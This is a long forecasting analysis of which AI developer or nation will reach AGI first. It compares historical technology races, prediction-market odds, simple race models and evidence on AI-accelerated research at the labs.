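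| Race | Forecast | Outcome | Winner's lead | View of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, Allies against Germany | 1940–43: Germany may be ahead | US test in July 1945 | Germany never finished | Far too strong |
| Atomic bomb, Soviet arrival | July 1949: most probably mid-1953 | 29 August 1949 | US by four years | Too weak |
| Intercontinental missiles | Early 1960: 140–200 Soviet launchers by mid-1961 | 4 launchers | US by about ten to one | Far too strong |
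| Human genome | May 1998: private draft by 2001, public sequence by 2005 | Both drafts in June 2000 | Official tie | Public project faster than its schedule |
| COVID-19 vaccine | Spring 2020: 12 to 18 months, with Oxford in front | Pfizer and BioNTech in December 2020 | One week over Moderna, by trial results | Favourite did not win |

### The German bomb

Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and many physicists who had fled the Nazis assumed that Germany would turn it into a weapon. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) quotes the memorandum that started the British programme in 1940. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who wrote the memorandum, thought it important to begin production "as soon and as rapidly as possible", in case Germany had the bomb or would get it. They gave no date or probability, so we can't score their accuracy.

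Germany had an early lead on some measures. Its war office set up a secret nuclear project in the spring of 1939, and in April 1942 its physicists showed that a reactor could produce more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. But they never achieved a self-sustaining reaction. They had wrongly measured how well graphite works in a reactor, so they depended on scarce heavy water, and the government gave the project low priority from 1942.

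The Americans achieved a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in December 1942 and feared that Germany had done so years earlier. By mid-1943, some of the Americans were studying radioactive poisons as weapons because they thought Germany might use them. Ord finds it puzzling that the Allies sabotaged Germany's heavy-water supply but hardly spied on its nuclear project until after D-Day.

Fear of Germany certainly sped up the Allied work. Einstein, who had signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb. But fear alone didn't produce a large programme. The US spent only $15 million in the three years after that letter and more than a hundred times as much in the next three. Spending rose after British scientists had shown that a bomb was feasible and one of them, Mark Oliphant, had flown to the US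 to convince the Americans. Signs of American work also slightly accelerated the German programme.

### The Soviet bomb

After the Second World War, American analysts underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. In October 1946 they expected one between 1950 and 1953, according to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005). By July 1948 they had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one. Steury writes that the projections became "more precise but less accurate". The analysts repeated both dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its bomb.

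They repeated the forecast on 20 September, although an American aircraft had picked up radioactive traces of the test on 3 September (Burr 2009). The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, then told Congress that the estimate had been wrong by only "a few months". He was counting from mid-1950, a date he had told President Truman was only "remotely possible" (*Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, Atomic Archive). The error was 46 months if counted from the date given as most probable.

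The analysts had based their forecast on how long the American project took. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviets had at best a small reactor like the one the US first ran in December 1942, and they called January 1950 the "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb. That allowed 31 months, the same time the Americans had taken from their first reactor to their first test. The Soviets tested a bomb four months before that limit. They knew that a bomb would work, had captured German scientists and uranium, and had spies inside the American project. Burr and Ord both estimate that espionage saved the Soviets one to two years.

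The other mistake was to trust a supposed bottleneck. Pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little usable uranium, but they had missed deposits in the Urals that the Soviets were mining. A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, a metal used to extract uranium. The entire US made 3 to 5 tons a year. The shipments implied up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but analysts gave more weight to the surveys and concluded that the Soviet programme was going badly.

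The analysts also tracked the wrong production route. A cover note to the July 1949 estimate by the State Department (1949) reported definite proof of a large heavy-water programme and "not even low grade rumors" of reactor-grade graphite. It left open the possibility of a graphite reactor, which the Soviets were using, according to Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. British intelligence came closer, forecasting a bomb by January 1951, but it relied on the same belief about uranium, so the agreement between the two allies was weaker evidence than it looked.

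The Soviets kept their test secret partly to avoid giving the Americans a reason to speed up. Burr thinks its discovery helped prompt NSC 68, the 1950 policy paper that called for massive American military spending.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and in February 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that it was mass-producing them. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975) compares the main American forecast, approved in February 1960, with the number of launchers the Soviets were later found to have had.

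| Middle of | Forecast by US intelligence | Air Force dissent | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| 1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 |
| 1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |

The forecast of Soviet missile numbers for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. Analysts had watched the Soviets test the SS-6 missile repeatedly and reasonably assumed they would deploy it widely. They didn't know that Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a smaller successor, because the SS-6 was cumbersome and could not stay fueled for long.

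Some evidence at the time suggested that the Soviet missile program was behind the forecasts. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 more tests by July 1959, but by August the Soviets had made only 15. In this case, comparison with American experience also pointed correctly to a smaller force. It implied that 500 missiles might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, and nobody could find signs of a workforce near that size. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch locations and confirmed only the known test range.

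The Air Force replied that the search was failing to find the evidence. This was hard to refute because American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and the flights ended in May 1960 when the Soviets shot one down. The services also had money at stake. In the August 1960 estimate, the Air Force, which ran the bombers and long-range missiles, expected 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963. The CIA's director chose 400, and the Army and Navy chose 200, which was still more than double the real number.

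Satellite photographs and Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, then settled the matter. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the estimate of the current Soviet force to 10–25 launchers and forecast 75–125 for mid-1963. The actual number, 91, fell within that range. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, later wrote that the US had about forty ICBMs when the estimate was made.

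President Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, and in 1961 he accelerated the American missile programmes. Belief in a Soviet lead made the build-up easier to justify, but it can't have been the only cause, because the build-up continued after the gap had disappeared.

### The human genome

The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded international effort, began in 1990 and aimed to finish in 2005. In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter announced a company, later called Celera, that would use a faster method to sequence the genome within three years. That autumn the public project moved its target date up to 2003, and in 1999 it promised a working draft by the spring of 2000.

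President Clinton announced both drafts of the human genome on 26 June 2000, at a joint ceremony that officials had negotiated. Venter's predicted date was therefore within a year of the actual one, but a forecast of a single winner would have been hard to score. The two projects also weren't independent, because Celera added the public project's data to its own.

Of the five races, this is the clearest case of a rival speeding up the work, since the public project changed its schedule within months of Venter's announcement. Some of the acceleration would probably have come anyway, because both sides had access to new sequencing machines.

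### COVID-19 vaccines

Anthony Fauci, who headed the US institute for infectious diseases, said in March 2020 that a vaccine would take a year to a year and a half. American regulators authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 11 December, about nine months later. The vaccine arrived sooner than Fauci predicted, even though his estimate was already short compared with the many years most earlier vaccines had taken.

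Forecasts of which developer would be first were less accurate. In April 2020, much of the press reported that the University of Oxford was leading. Sarah Gilbert, who led its vaccine team, said she was 80% confident that the vaccine would work and that it could be ready by September. It worked, but Britain authorised it on 30 December, four weeks after Pfizer's. Moderna started human trials in March, more than a month before Pfizer's partner BioNTech, but announced its main results a week after Pfizer.

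It is hard to say how much rivalry sped up the development of COVID-19 vaccines, because the pandemic gave every developer reason to hurry and governments paid for doses before anyone knew which vaccines worked. National competition probably influenced Russia, which registered its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before the large trial that normally comes first.

### Discoveries made more than once

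Sociologists have long argued that the date of a discovery depends less on the discoverer than on what everyone in the field already knows. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, Merton (1961) drew on a study of 264 such cases to argue that independent repetition is normal, and that many discoveries look unique only because other researchers stopped when they saw they had been beaten.

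Near-ties seem most likely just after someone publishes a result that the rivals all lacked, as happened in the early work on the atomic bomb. Ord notes that only two physicists, Leo Szilard and Lev Landau, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in the six years before the news of fission. Physicists had been causing fission in their laboratories for four years without recognising it. Once the news was out, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week. American scientists worked out the idea of a plutonium bomb in May 1940, German scientists in July and British scientists early in 1941.

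It can be easier to predict when a technology race will be won than who will win it. Suppose four labs are equally good, and their finishing dates are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one year. The winner's finishing date then has a standard deviation of about eight months, but a forecaster who names a winner will be right only a quarter of the time. The runner-up finishes about nine months later on average.

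This advantage shrinks if something can delay or speed up all four labs together. If that shared effect also has a standard deviation of a year, the uncertainty about the first date rises to about 15 months, but each lab's chance of being first stays the same.

The lists of repeated discoveries are weaker evidence than their length suggests, because they leave out how many discoveries nobody repeated and often treat quite different pieces of work as the same invention. Building something also takes more than the idea. All five major powers in the Second World War attempted an atomic bomb, but only the US, working with Britain, completed one before the war ended. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb* argues that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have come several years later, probably in several countries at once. If this guess is right, one country's intensive effort can turn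 a likely tie into a four-year lead.

### Recurring errors

American intelligence underestimated Soviet progress on the atomic bomb in 1949 and overestimated the Soviet missile force in 1960, so a forecaster can't simply correct every estimate of a secretive rival in the same direction. In both cases analysts interpreted missing evidence to suit what they already believed. They took the lack of rumours about graphite as evidence against a graphite reactor, but when they found no launch sites, they assumed the sites were well hidden. It helps to write down beforehand what signs a rival's project should produce and how likely an observer would be to notice them.

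An early lead was also a poor predictor of who would win. Germany led in reactor experiments, the Soviet Union in missile flights and Moderna in human trials, but none of them won by the measure in the first table.

Several of these races have more than one possible winner because people decided late what counted as winning. The Soviets flew an ICBM about 15 months before the first full-range American flight, but Ord's table of first ICBMs dates the American one to 1959 and the Soviet one to 1960. He dates the Soviet hydrogen bomb to 1953, but notes that the test got most of its power from fission and that a "true" fusion bomb came only in 1955. The Soviet lag behind the American test of 1952 was therefore either nine months or about three years. The genome drafts of 2000 had large gaps, and researchers published the first complete sequence in 2022. Russia won the vaccine race if registration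 is enough.

The measure of who is ahead can also change during a race. In January 1960 the US defence secretary, Thomas Gates, said there was no missile gap because analysts now estimated what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. Senators demanded to know why the measure had changed. The criteria for reaching AGI are vaguer than those used in any of these races.

### How far the comparison holds

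Five famous races are a biased sample. People remember races that were close or that they wrongly believed were close, as with Germany's atomic bomb program. Races that everyone predicted correctly are less memorable, so this sample probably exaggerates both how narrow the leads are and how often forecasters fail. Choosing the races before looking up who won would make the test fairer, as would including slow, scattered progress such as that in semiconductors, which Ord suggests as a contrast. He also warns against basing expectations too closely on the bomb.

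The five cases also amount to fewer than five independent ones. Three concern weapons programmes, and in two of those the same American agencies were watching the same country. The table therefore can't give a reliable percentage for how often the favourite loses.

AI developers are also much easier to observe than Soviet weapons designers were. They release many models a year, and outsiders can test each one, whereas the CIA had little beyond test flights, intercepted letters and shipping records. For released models, forecasters are in roughly the same position as American intelligence in September 1961, when photographs made a good two-year forecast possible. For models that companies keep to themselves, their position is closer to that of 1959, and they have to judge boasts and gaps in the evidence. Estimates that rest on one bottleneck, such as China's supply of advanced chips, need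 a check that was never made on the uranium estimate. Forecasters should ask what the rival would be producing if the bottleneck were not real, and then look for it.

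## Estimating who will be first

Only a few forecasters have estimated each developer's chance of building AGI first, and their questions have weaknesses. The main source is Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), which opened in August 2025. The table adds the values shown on Metaculus in October 2025 and June 2026. We calculated the figures in this section that have no named source.

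| Date of copy | Alphabet (Google) | OpenAI | Anthropic | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 33% | 23% | 18% | 58 |
| November 2025 | 35% | 21% | 18% | 61 |
| June 2026 | 33% | 22% | 26% | 78 |

By October 2026 the question had 98 forecasters, according to a list on Metaculus that leaves out the percentages.

Alphabet has remained forecasters' favorite even though Google has seldom held the ECI record. Forecasters presumably give weight to Alphabet's money and chips, or doubt that today's rankings will last.

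Forecasters have little reason to keep their forecasts up to date. The question stays open until 31 December 2075, and one of its scores, the spot score, counts only the forecasts that stood on 11 August 2025, four days after the question opened. Updating a forecast after later news can't improve that score. Real money wouldn't fully solve the problem. Someone who pays 25 cents for a contract she thinks is worth 35 expects a 40% gain, which is about 9% a year if AGI arrives in four years and 0.7% a year if it takes fifty.

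The forecast that the first AGI will come from a government project was 11% in October 2025, with 94 forecasters, and still 11% a year later, with 97. That estimate may be right, but hardly any new forecasters had contributed to it. Metaculus also gives an 87% chance that a for-profit company will be first. An October 2024 copy of MaxR's *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* showed a 4% forecast for a university.

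Play-money markets have different favourites. In November 2025, Manifold's *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* gave OpenAI and Microsoft 29%, Google 24%, Anthropic 12%, xAI 10% and governments 9%. The Information found two other Manifold markets with Google DeepMind as the favourite. The first market pays out on whoever has made the most progress if nobody has built AGI by 2030, so its odds partly reflect who traders expect to be leading at the end of 2029.

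Less evidence is available on whether the United States or China will be first. A Manifold question on which country will announce AGI first resolves to "no" if neither has done so by the end of 2030, so a low price could just mean that traders expect AGI after 2030. Metaculus's June figures give the three American companies a combined 81%. That leaves at most 19% for all Chinese labs together, and the same 19% also covers xAI, Meta and every other developer.

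### A race with constant hazards

The simplest model gives each developer a constant hazard, *h*, of reaching the AGI threshold. The chance density that developer *i* finishes at time *t*, with nobody ahead of it, is h_i × e^(−(h_1 + … + h_n)t). Adding this up over all times gives

P(i is first) = h_i / (h_1 + … + h_n).

If three labs have hazards of 10%, 6% and 4% a year, their chances of being first are 50%, 30% and 20%. In this model, a lab's current lead affects its chance of being first only if the lead justifies a higher hazard.

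A lab that is a year behind is very unlikely to build AGI next week, so the model should start each lab's hazard only when AGI comes within its reach. Suppose two labs then have the same monthly hazard *h*, and the second gets within reach *d* months after the first. The first lab's chance of winning is 1 − ½e^(−hd). A short lead therefore matters mainly when the average wait once AGI is within reach, 1/*h*, is also short. With a three-month lead, the first lab wins 53% of the time if that wait is four years and 70% of the time if it is six months.

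### A lead against noise

The second model gives each lab an expected finishing date and an error around it. Lab B is expected to finish *d* months after lab A:

T_A = m + C + e_A

T_B = m + d + C + e_B

Here *m* is A's expected date and *C* is the common shock, an event that delays or speeds up both labs together. The errors e_A and e_B belong to each lab separately, and both are normal with standard deviation *s*. Subtracting one line from the other removes *m* and *C*, leaving T_B − T_A = d + e_B − e_A. The difference between two independent errors has a standard deviation of s√2, so

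P(A is first) = Φ(d / (s√2)),

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. Against three equal rivals there is no formula as short, but a numerical integral gives the answer.

| Error *s* for each lab | Three-month lead over one rival | Three-month lead over each of three equal rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 76% | 55% |
| 6 months | 64% | 39% |
| 12 months | 57% | 32% |
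| No lead, any *s* | 50% | 25% |

Most of the uncertainty about AGI's date concerns how hard AGI is to build. That affects every lab, so it belongs in *C*, but people often mistakenly use the whole uncertainty as *s*. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for the first general AI system runs from March 2028 to October 2036, which implies a standard deviation of roughly six years. Using that as *s* would give a lab with a three-month lead only a 51% chance of being first.

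Common shocks also cancel out in the constant-hazard race. If a chip shortage halves every lab's hazard, the shares stay the same. But a shock that affects labs unequally changes *d*, and a long delay for every lab raises *s* because the labs' separate errors have more time to build up.

### Which model fits the record

Each past ECI record was a small race between labs with a known winner. When OpenAI held the record, it also set the next one in 8 of 14 cases. When another lab held it, OpenAI set the next one in 5 of 6. So holding the record did not help OpenAI set the next one, as the constant-hazard model predicts. It may even have made OpenAI less likely to do so, since a lab that has just released its best model isn't due for another, but with 20 cases the difference could easily be chance.

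Fixed scores are a closer analogue to an AGI threshold. Anthropic was first to reach 130 and 170, and OpenAI was first to reach every five-point mark from 135 to 165. For the eight marks after 130, predicting that the previous winner would win again would have been right six times, and always predicting OpenAI would have been right seven times. A lab's long-run strength therefore seems to predict the next winner at least as well as its current lead does, but these marks can't properly separate the two because OpenAI was usually both the strongest lab and the one in front.

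The hazards haven't stayed constant either. Anthropic set 2 of the first 17 records in the table and 3 of the last 4.

The same data give a rough value for *s*. The release dates given earlier show when OpenAI and Anthropic each reached twelve of the record scores. For example, Anthropic was 84 days ahead at 130 points, OpenAI was 222 days ahead at o3's 147, and Anthropic was 86 days ahead at Fable 5's 162.5. Across the twelve, OpenAI was ahead by 59 days on average, with a standard deviation of 101 days. Dividing that standard deviation by √2 gives an *s* of about 2.4 months.

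That value suits a threshold just ahead of today's models. It is much too small for AGI several years away, because the lead keeps changing. Within two years it shifted about ten months in OpenAI's favour and then about ten months back. An *s* of six to twelve months is more reasonable, and gives a developer with a three-month lead over one rival a 57 to 64% chance of reaching AGI before that rival.

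### What public scores leave out

METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company had three unreleased models, whose training finished between July and October. Anthropic's published estimate was that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. METR got 1.9 by including the unreleased models.

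If all labs hide leads of similar but unknown size, the forecast becomes less certain. With a standard deviation of *u* for each lab's hidden lead, the formula becomes Φ(d / √(2(s² + u²))). When *s* and *u* are both three months, a lab with a three-month public lead has a 69% chance of being first, instead of 76%. When *s* is twelve months, the same *u* makes hardly any difference. One lab hiding a larger lead than the others matters more, because that changes *d* itself.

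Because labs can keep models hidden, the first to build AGI may also not be the first to announce it. Metaculus forecasters estimate how long the first AGI will have been online before its public debut, as later judged by historians. In October 2025 the median was 1,334 hours, or about eight weeks, and the middle half of forecasts ran from 11 days to almost eight months. A gap that long could reverse the order of two close rivals. Manifold's thinly traded *AI Singularity (props)* instead covers claims of AGI. In March 2026, it gave OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind each a 10% to 12% chance of claiming AGI before 2027, which hardly distinguishes them.

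**Compute and talent.** A benchmark score measures a finished model and is a poor guide to how many experiments the lab can run next year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of models it released.

The same paper cites estimates that the leading labs' headcount has been doubling or tripling every year. At that rate, half to two-thirds of a lab's staff joined within the past year. A lab with the best researchers today could lose that advantage long before AGI, although a few senior people may matter more than total headcount.

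**Willingness to delay.** A lab that stops for three months loses three months of its lead. OpenAI took that risk when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. If *s* is six months, the delay alone would reduce a 64% chance of being first to 50%. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported Amodei's call in September for a slower pace. If all the labs slowed equally, the slowdown would be a common shock and would not change the odds, but METR found that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed by October.

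### Does AI-driven research widen a lead?

We have so far treated the lead *d* as fixed, but whether it stays fixed is the main dispute about the race. A lab with a better model might use it to do better research, build the next model sooner and pull further ahead. *State of play of AI progress* identifies this feedback as central to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project. The scenario assumes that very strong coding agents will develop into research agents.

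METR's findings are the best evidence that the feedback has begun. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it.

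The report has large weaknesses, and METR states most of them. The index behind the estimate measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

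Figures from inside the labs are more dramatic but harder to interpret:

- Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents, according to The Decoder. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.
- In a March survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview raised their output fourfold. By October, staff answering informal polls put the benefit of the newest internal model at about twelvefold, which METR treated as very weak evidence.
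- OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues report. That shows how heavily the company uses its models, not how much faster its research has become.

In July, METR (2026) tried to estimate how much the growth in code output had sped up researchers. If coding took half of their time before AI and code output grew eightfold, a standard production formula gives a speed-up of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. Allowing for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7 times. These estimates all assume that a line of code is worth as much now as it was before AI, but AI-written code is often wordier.

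Even if the acceleration is real, the leader's advantage in months won't necessarily grow. If two labs improve at a rate that depends only on how capable their models already are, the second lab follows the same path as the first, a fixed number of months later, however steep the path becomes. At 14 ECI points a year, a lab that is 5 points ahead has a lead of 4.3 months. If each lab's pace doubles when it reaches a certain level, the gap grows to 10 points once both have reached that level, but the lead is still 4.3 months.

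AI-driven research could therefore leave the winner far more powerful than the runner-up without much changing who wins. It would improve the leader's odds somewhat, because a shorter race leaves less time for errors to build up. If *s* fell from twelve months to six, a developer with a three-month lead over one rival would have a 64% chance of winning instead of 57%.

The lead, measured in months, will grow only if the leader has an advantage that the follower doesn't get when it reaches the same level. The most likely advantage is money. Cunningham and colleagues include a loop in which better models earn more revenue, which buys more chips and data, and they note that this loop already operates within single firms. They warn that fairly small differences in technical skill between developers could lead to large gaps in capability and power.

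The lead shrinks if followers get help that the leader didn't have, such as cheaper chips, published methods, former employees of the leader or the outputs of its models. Anthropic is worried about revealing its methods. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report partly because the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If he's right, rivals could copy whatever is speeding Anthropic up, and secrecy protects the lead.

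Benchmark results for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro no longer support the claim that ideas spread quickly. In October, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported that the model had scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 and two points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. But on version 5 of the index, which uses different tests, it trails Astra by ten points. China's lag on the ECI hasn't clearly shrunk either.

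**How strong is the loop?** Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on capability) > 1.

They set the first at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. They set the third at 6.5 based on the relation between ECI scores and training compute. The second must then exceed 1/6.5, which means one extra ECI point has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. To estimate how close the labs are, they divide the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff across the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives a gain of about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09).

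By this estimate, the loop would need to be a little under twice as strong to sustain itself. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain were twofold, each point would add only about 4%, and the loop would need to be three or four times as strong. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam puts the shortfall at 5 to 10 times. He argues that AI still automates only short pieces of research and that each further gain takes more resources.

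Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes a similar argument by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. It also gives a reply from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects models to improve at AI research as they did at mathematics, where they went from poor to superhuman within a few years because they could be trained on problems with checkable answers. Patel's comparison works best for tasks such as making code run faster. It is weaker for deciding which large experiment to run, because checking the answer may take a lab weeks and a great deal of computing power.

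A shortage of computing power for experiments is the most common reason to doubt the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better algorithms also reduce the computing power experiments need, so software progress could keep accelerating on the same hardware. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic in the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion and changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the study.

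The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues came out seven weeks before METR's report and averages over about 15 months, so it could easily miss a recent increase. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration is clear only when one counts Anthropic's internal models, and that a simple extrapolation puts full automation of AI research less than a year away. He adds that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck.

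None of this shows whether Anthropic is gaining a larger lead, because METR studied only one company. OpenAI and Google may have accelerated just as much, in which case each company's odds of being first would be unchanged. Most models of self-improvement also treat AI research as a single project. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) is an exception and examines how competition and collaboration between research groups alter the feedback. A study like METR's at two labs over the same months would be much better evidence about leads than another study at Anthropic.

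Until then, it makes sense to keep *d* constant in months, as in the path argument, and to test a wider lead as an alternative.

### A worked estimate

This section estimates which developer will first release a system that meets a fixed AGI threshold several years away. The estimate covers five entrants and averages the results of three methods.

The first method is the lead model. OpenAI and Anthropic start level because GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are tied at the top of the ECI. Google starts three months behind, roughly how long it took to match GPT-5. The best of the other American labs starts six months behind, and the best Chinese lab seven. Every lab has an *s* of twelve months. A spreadsheet can reproduce this by drawing each lab's date as its lag plus 12 × NORM.S.INV(RAND()), recording which lab has the earliest date, and repeating this 10,000 times. The simulation can leave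 out common shocks.

The second method is the constant-hazard race, with each lab's hazard proportional to the number of ECI records it has set since GPT-4. OpenAI has 13, Anthropic 5 and Google 2. Each of the five entrants also gets one imaginary record, so that none has a zero chance of winning. The third method is the Metaculus forecast from June 2026.

| Developer | Lead model | Constant hazard | Metaculus | Average |
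|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28% | 56% | 22% | 35% |
| Anthropic | 28% | 24% | 26% | 26% |
| Google | 20% | 12% | 33% | 22% |
| Everyone else | 25% | 8% | 19% | 17% |

The equal weights are a judgement, because there is no finished AGI race to fit them to. The three methods disagree most about OpenAI and Google, and the inputs matter more than the arithmetic:

- **Counting records.** OpenAI's 13 include many models that beat its own previous best. Counting only the times a lab took the record from a rival gives OpenAI 5, Anthropic 4 and Google 2. The averages become 29% for OpenAI, 28% for Anthropic, 24% for Google and 19% for everyone else, so OpenAI's advantage almost disappears.
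- **A hidden lead.** If Anthropic's unreleased models put it three months further ahead of every rival than the public scores suggest, its chance in the lead model rises from 28% to 35%, and its average from 26% to 28%.
- **Less noise.** With an *s* of six months, OpenAI and Anthropic each get 35% in the lead model and Google gets 17%. The chance for the best Chinese lab falls from 12% to 6%.

Using a different threshold for AGI can matter more than any of these. All the lags and records above come from software tests, so the estimate is of little use if the definition of AGI requires a robot to assemble a model car.

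## Estimating how rivalry between national programmes changes the date

Rivalry between the United States and China could bring AGI sooner by making both countries spend more and test less. It could also delay AGI, because rivals hide results and try to cut off each other's supplies. A national programme here means a country's AI developers and the state policy, money and chips that support them, whether or not a government runs the project.

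A forecaster needs to distinguish the date when anyone first builds AGI from the date when a particular country does. A measure that slows only China changes the first date only if China would otherwise have built AGI first. Calculations in this section without a named source are our own.

### A worked example

Effective compute combines the hardware a developer uses with the efficiency of its algorithms, so doubling either one counts the same. If AGI needs G times today's effective compute, hardware grows by a factor *h* each year, and algorithms improve by a factor *a*, the wait in years is

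T = ln G / ln(h × a).

Suppose AGI needs 1,000 times more effective compute and algorithms improve threefold a year, roughly the rate that Cunningham and colleagues assume. If hardware grows fourfold a year, the wait is ln 1,000 / ln 12, or 2.8 years. If rivalry raises hardware growth to fivefold, the wait falls by 2.7 months, to 2.6 years. A joint pause that stops both kinds of progress for a year would delay AGI by more than four times that amount.

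| Growth in effective compute still needed | Wait with 4x hardware | Wait with 5x hardware | 5x hardware and a one-year joint pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 11 months | 10 months | 22 months |
| 100 times | 22 months | 20 months | 32 months |
| 1,000 times | 33 months | 31 months | 43 months |
| 1,000,000 times | 67 months | 61 months | 73 months |

The threshold matters most, because each extra factor of ten adds 11 months to the slower path and nobody knows the right threshold to within a factor of ten. The faster hardware always shortens the wait by 8%, so it would make up for a one-year pause only if AGI were more than 12 years away.

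A narrower pause causes a shorter delay. In the 1,000-times case with fourfold growth, AGI comes 6.7 months later if only hardware stops growing for a year, and 5.3 months later if only algorithmic research stops for a year. A ban on large training runs might cause almost no delay if companies kept buying chips and improving algorithms, and the ban ended well before anyone was close to the threshold.

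The formula also assumes that more effective compute is enough to reach AGI. If AGI requires an idea that nobody has had yet, hardware growth is much less useful for predicting the date.

### The channels one at a time

The next table applies the same formula to each channel, starting from the 33-month wait. The assumed changes are illustrations, not estimates of what either government has caused.

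| Channel | Assumed change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| More spending | Hardware grows 5x a year, not 4x | 2.7 months sooner |
| Faster permits | All new hardware arrives six months earlier | 3.3 months sooner |
| Less testing | Release follows internal use at once, not after 105 days | 3.5 months sooner for the release only |
| Lighter rules | Governments drop reporting duties | Probably under a month sooner |
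| Export controls | Chinese hardware grows 3x a year, not 4x | 4.4 months later in China only |
| Secrecy | Algorithms improve 2.5x a year, not 3x | 2.6 months later |
| Duplicated work | A tenth of algorithmic progress goes to waste | 1.5 months later |
| Sabotage | The leader loses half its hardware once | 3.3 months later |
| Negotiated limits | All progress stops for a year | 12 months later |

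Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models was growing 4x to 5x a year, so the assumed jump from 4x to 5x is about as large as the uncertainty in the existing trend. Extra money also speeds this growth only if chip factories and power companies can supply more. If they can't, two countries bidding for the same chips mostly raise the price.

Anthropic used Mythos Preview for 105 days before releasing a similar model, and testing accounts for only part of that time. Lighter rules could not have prevented the pauses of 2026, because the companies chose to pause.

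**Export controls** slow the country that is behind. They may also bring the first AGI slightly closer, because chips that Nvidia can't sell in China are available to American buyers. Loosening the controls has the opposite effects. Over time, controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry, which would shrink the 4.4 months.

Secrecy could cancel the time saved by extra spending. If hardware grows fivefold a year but algorithms improve only 2.5-fold because labs stop learning from each other, the wait is half a month shorter than without the rivalry. However, American labs also have commercial reasons to hide their methods, and would keep most of them secret even if China had no AI industry.

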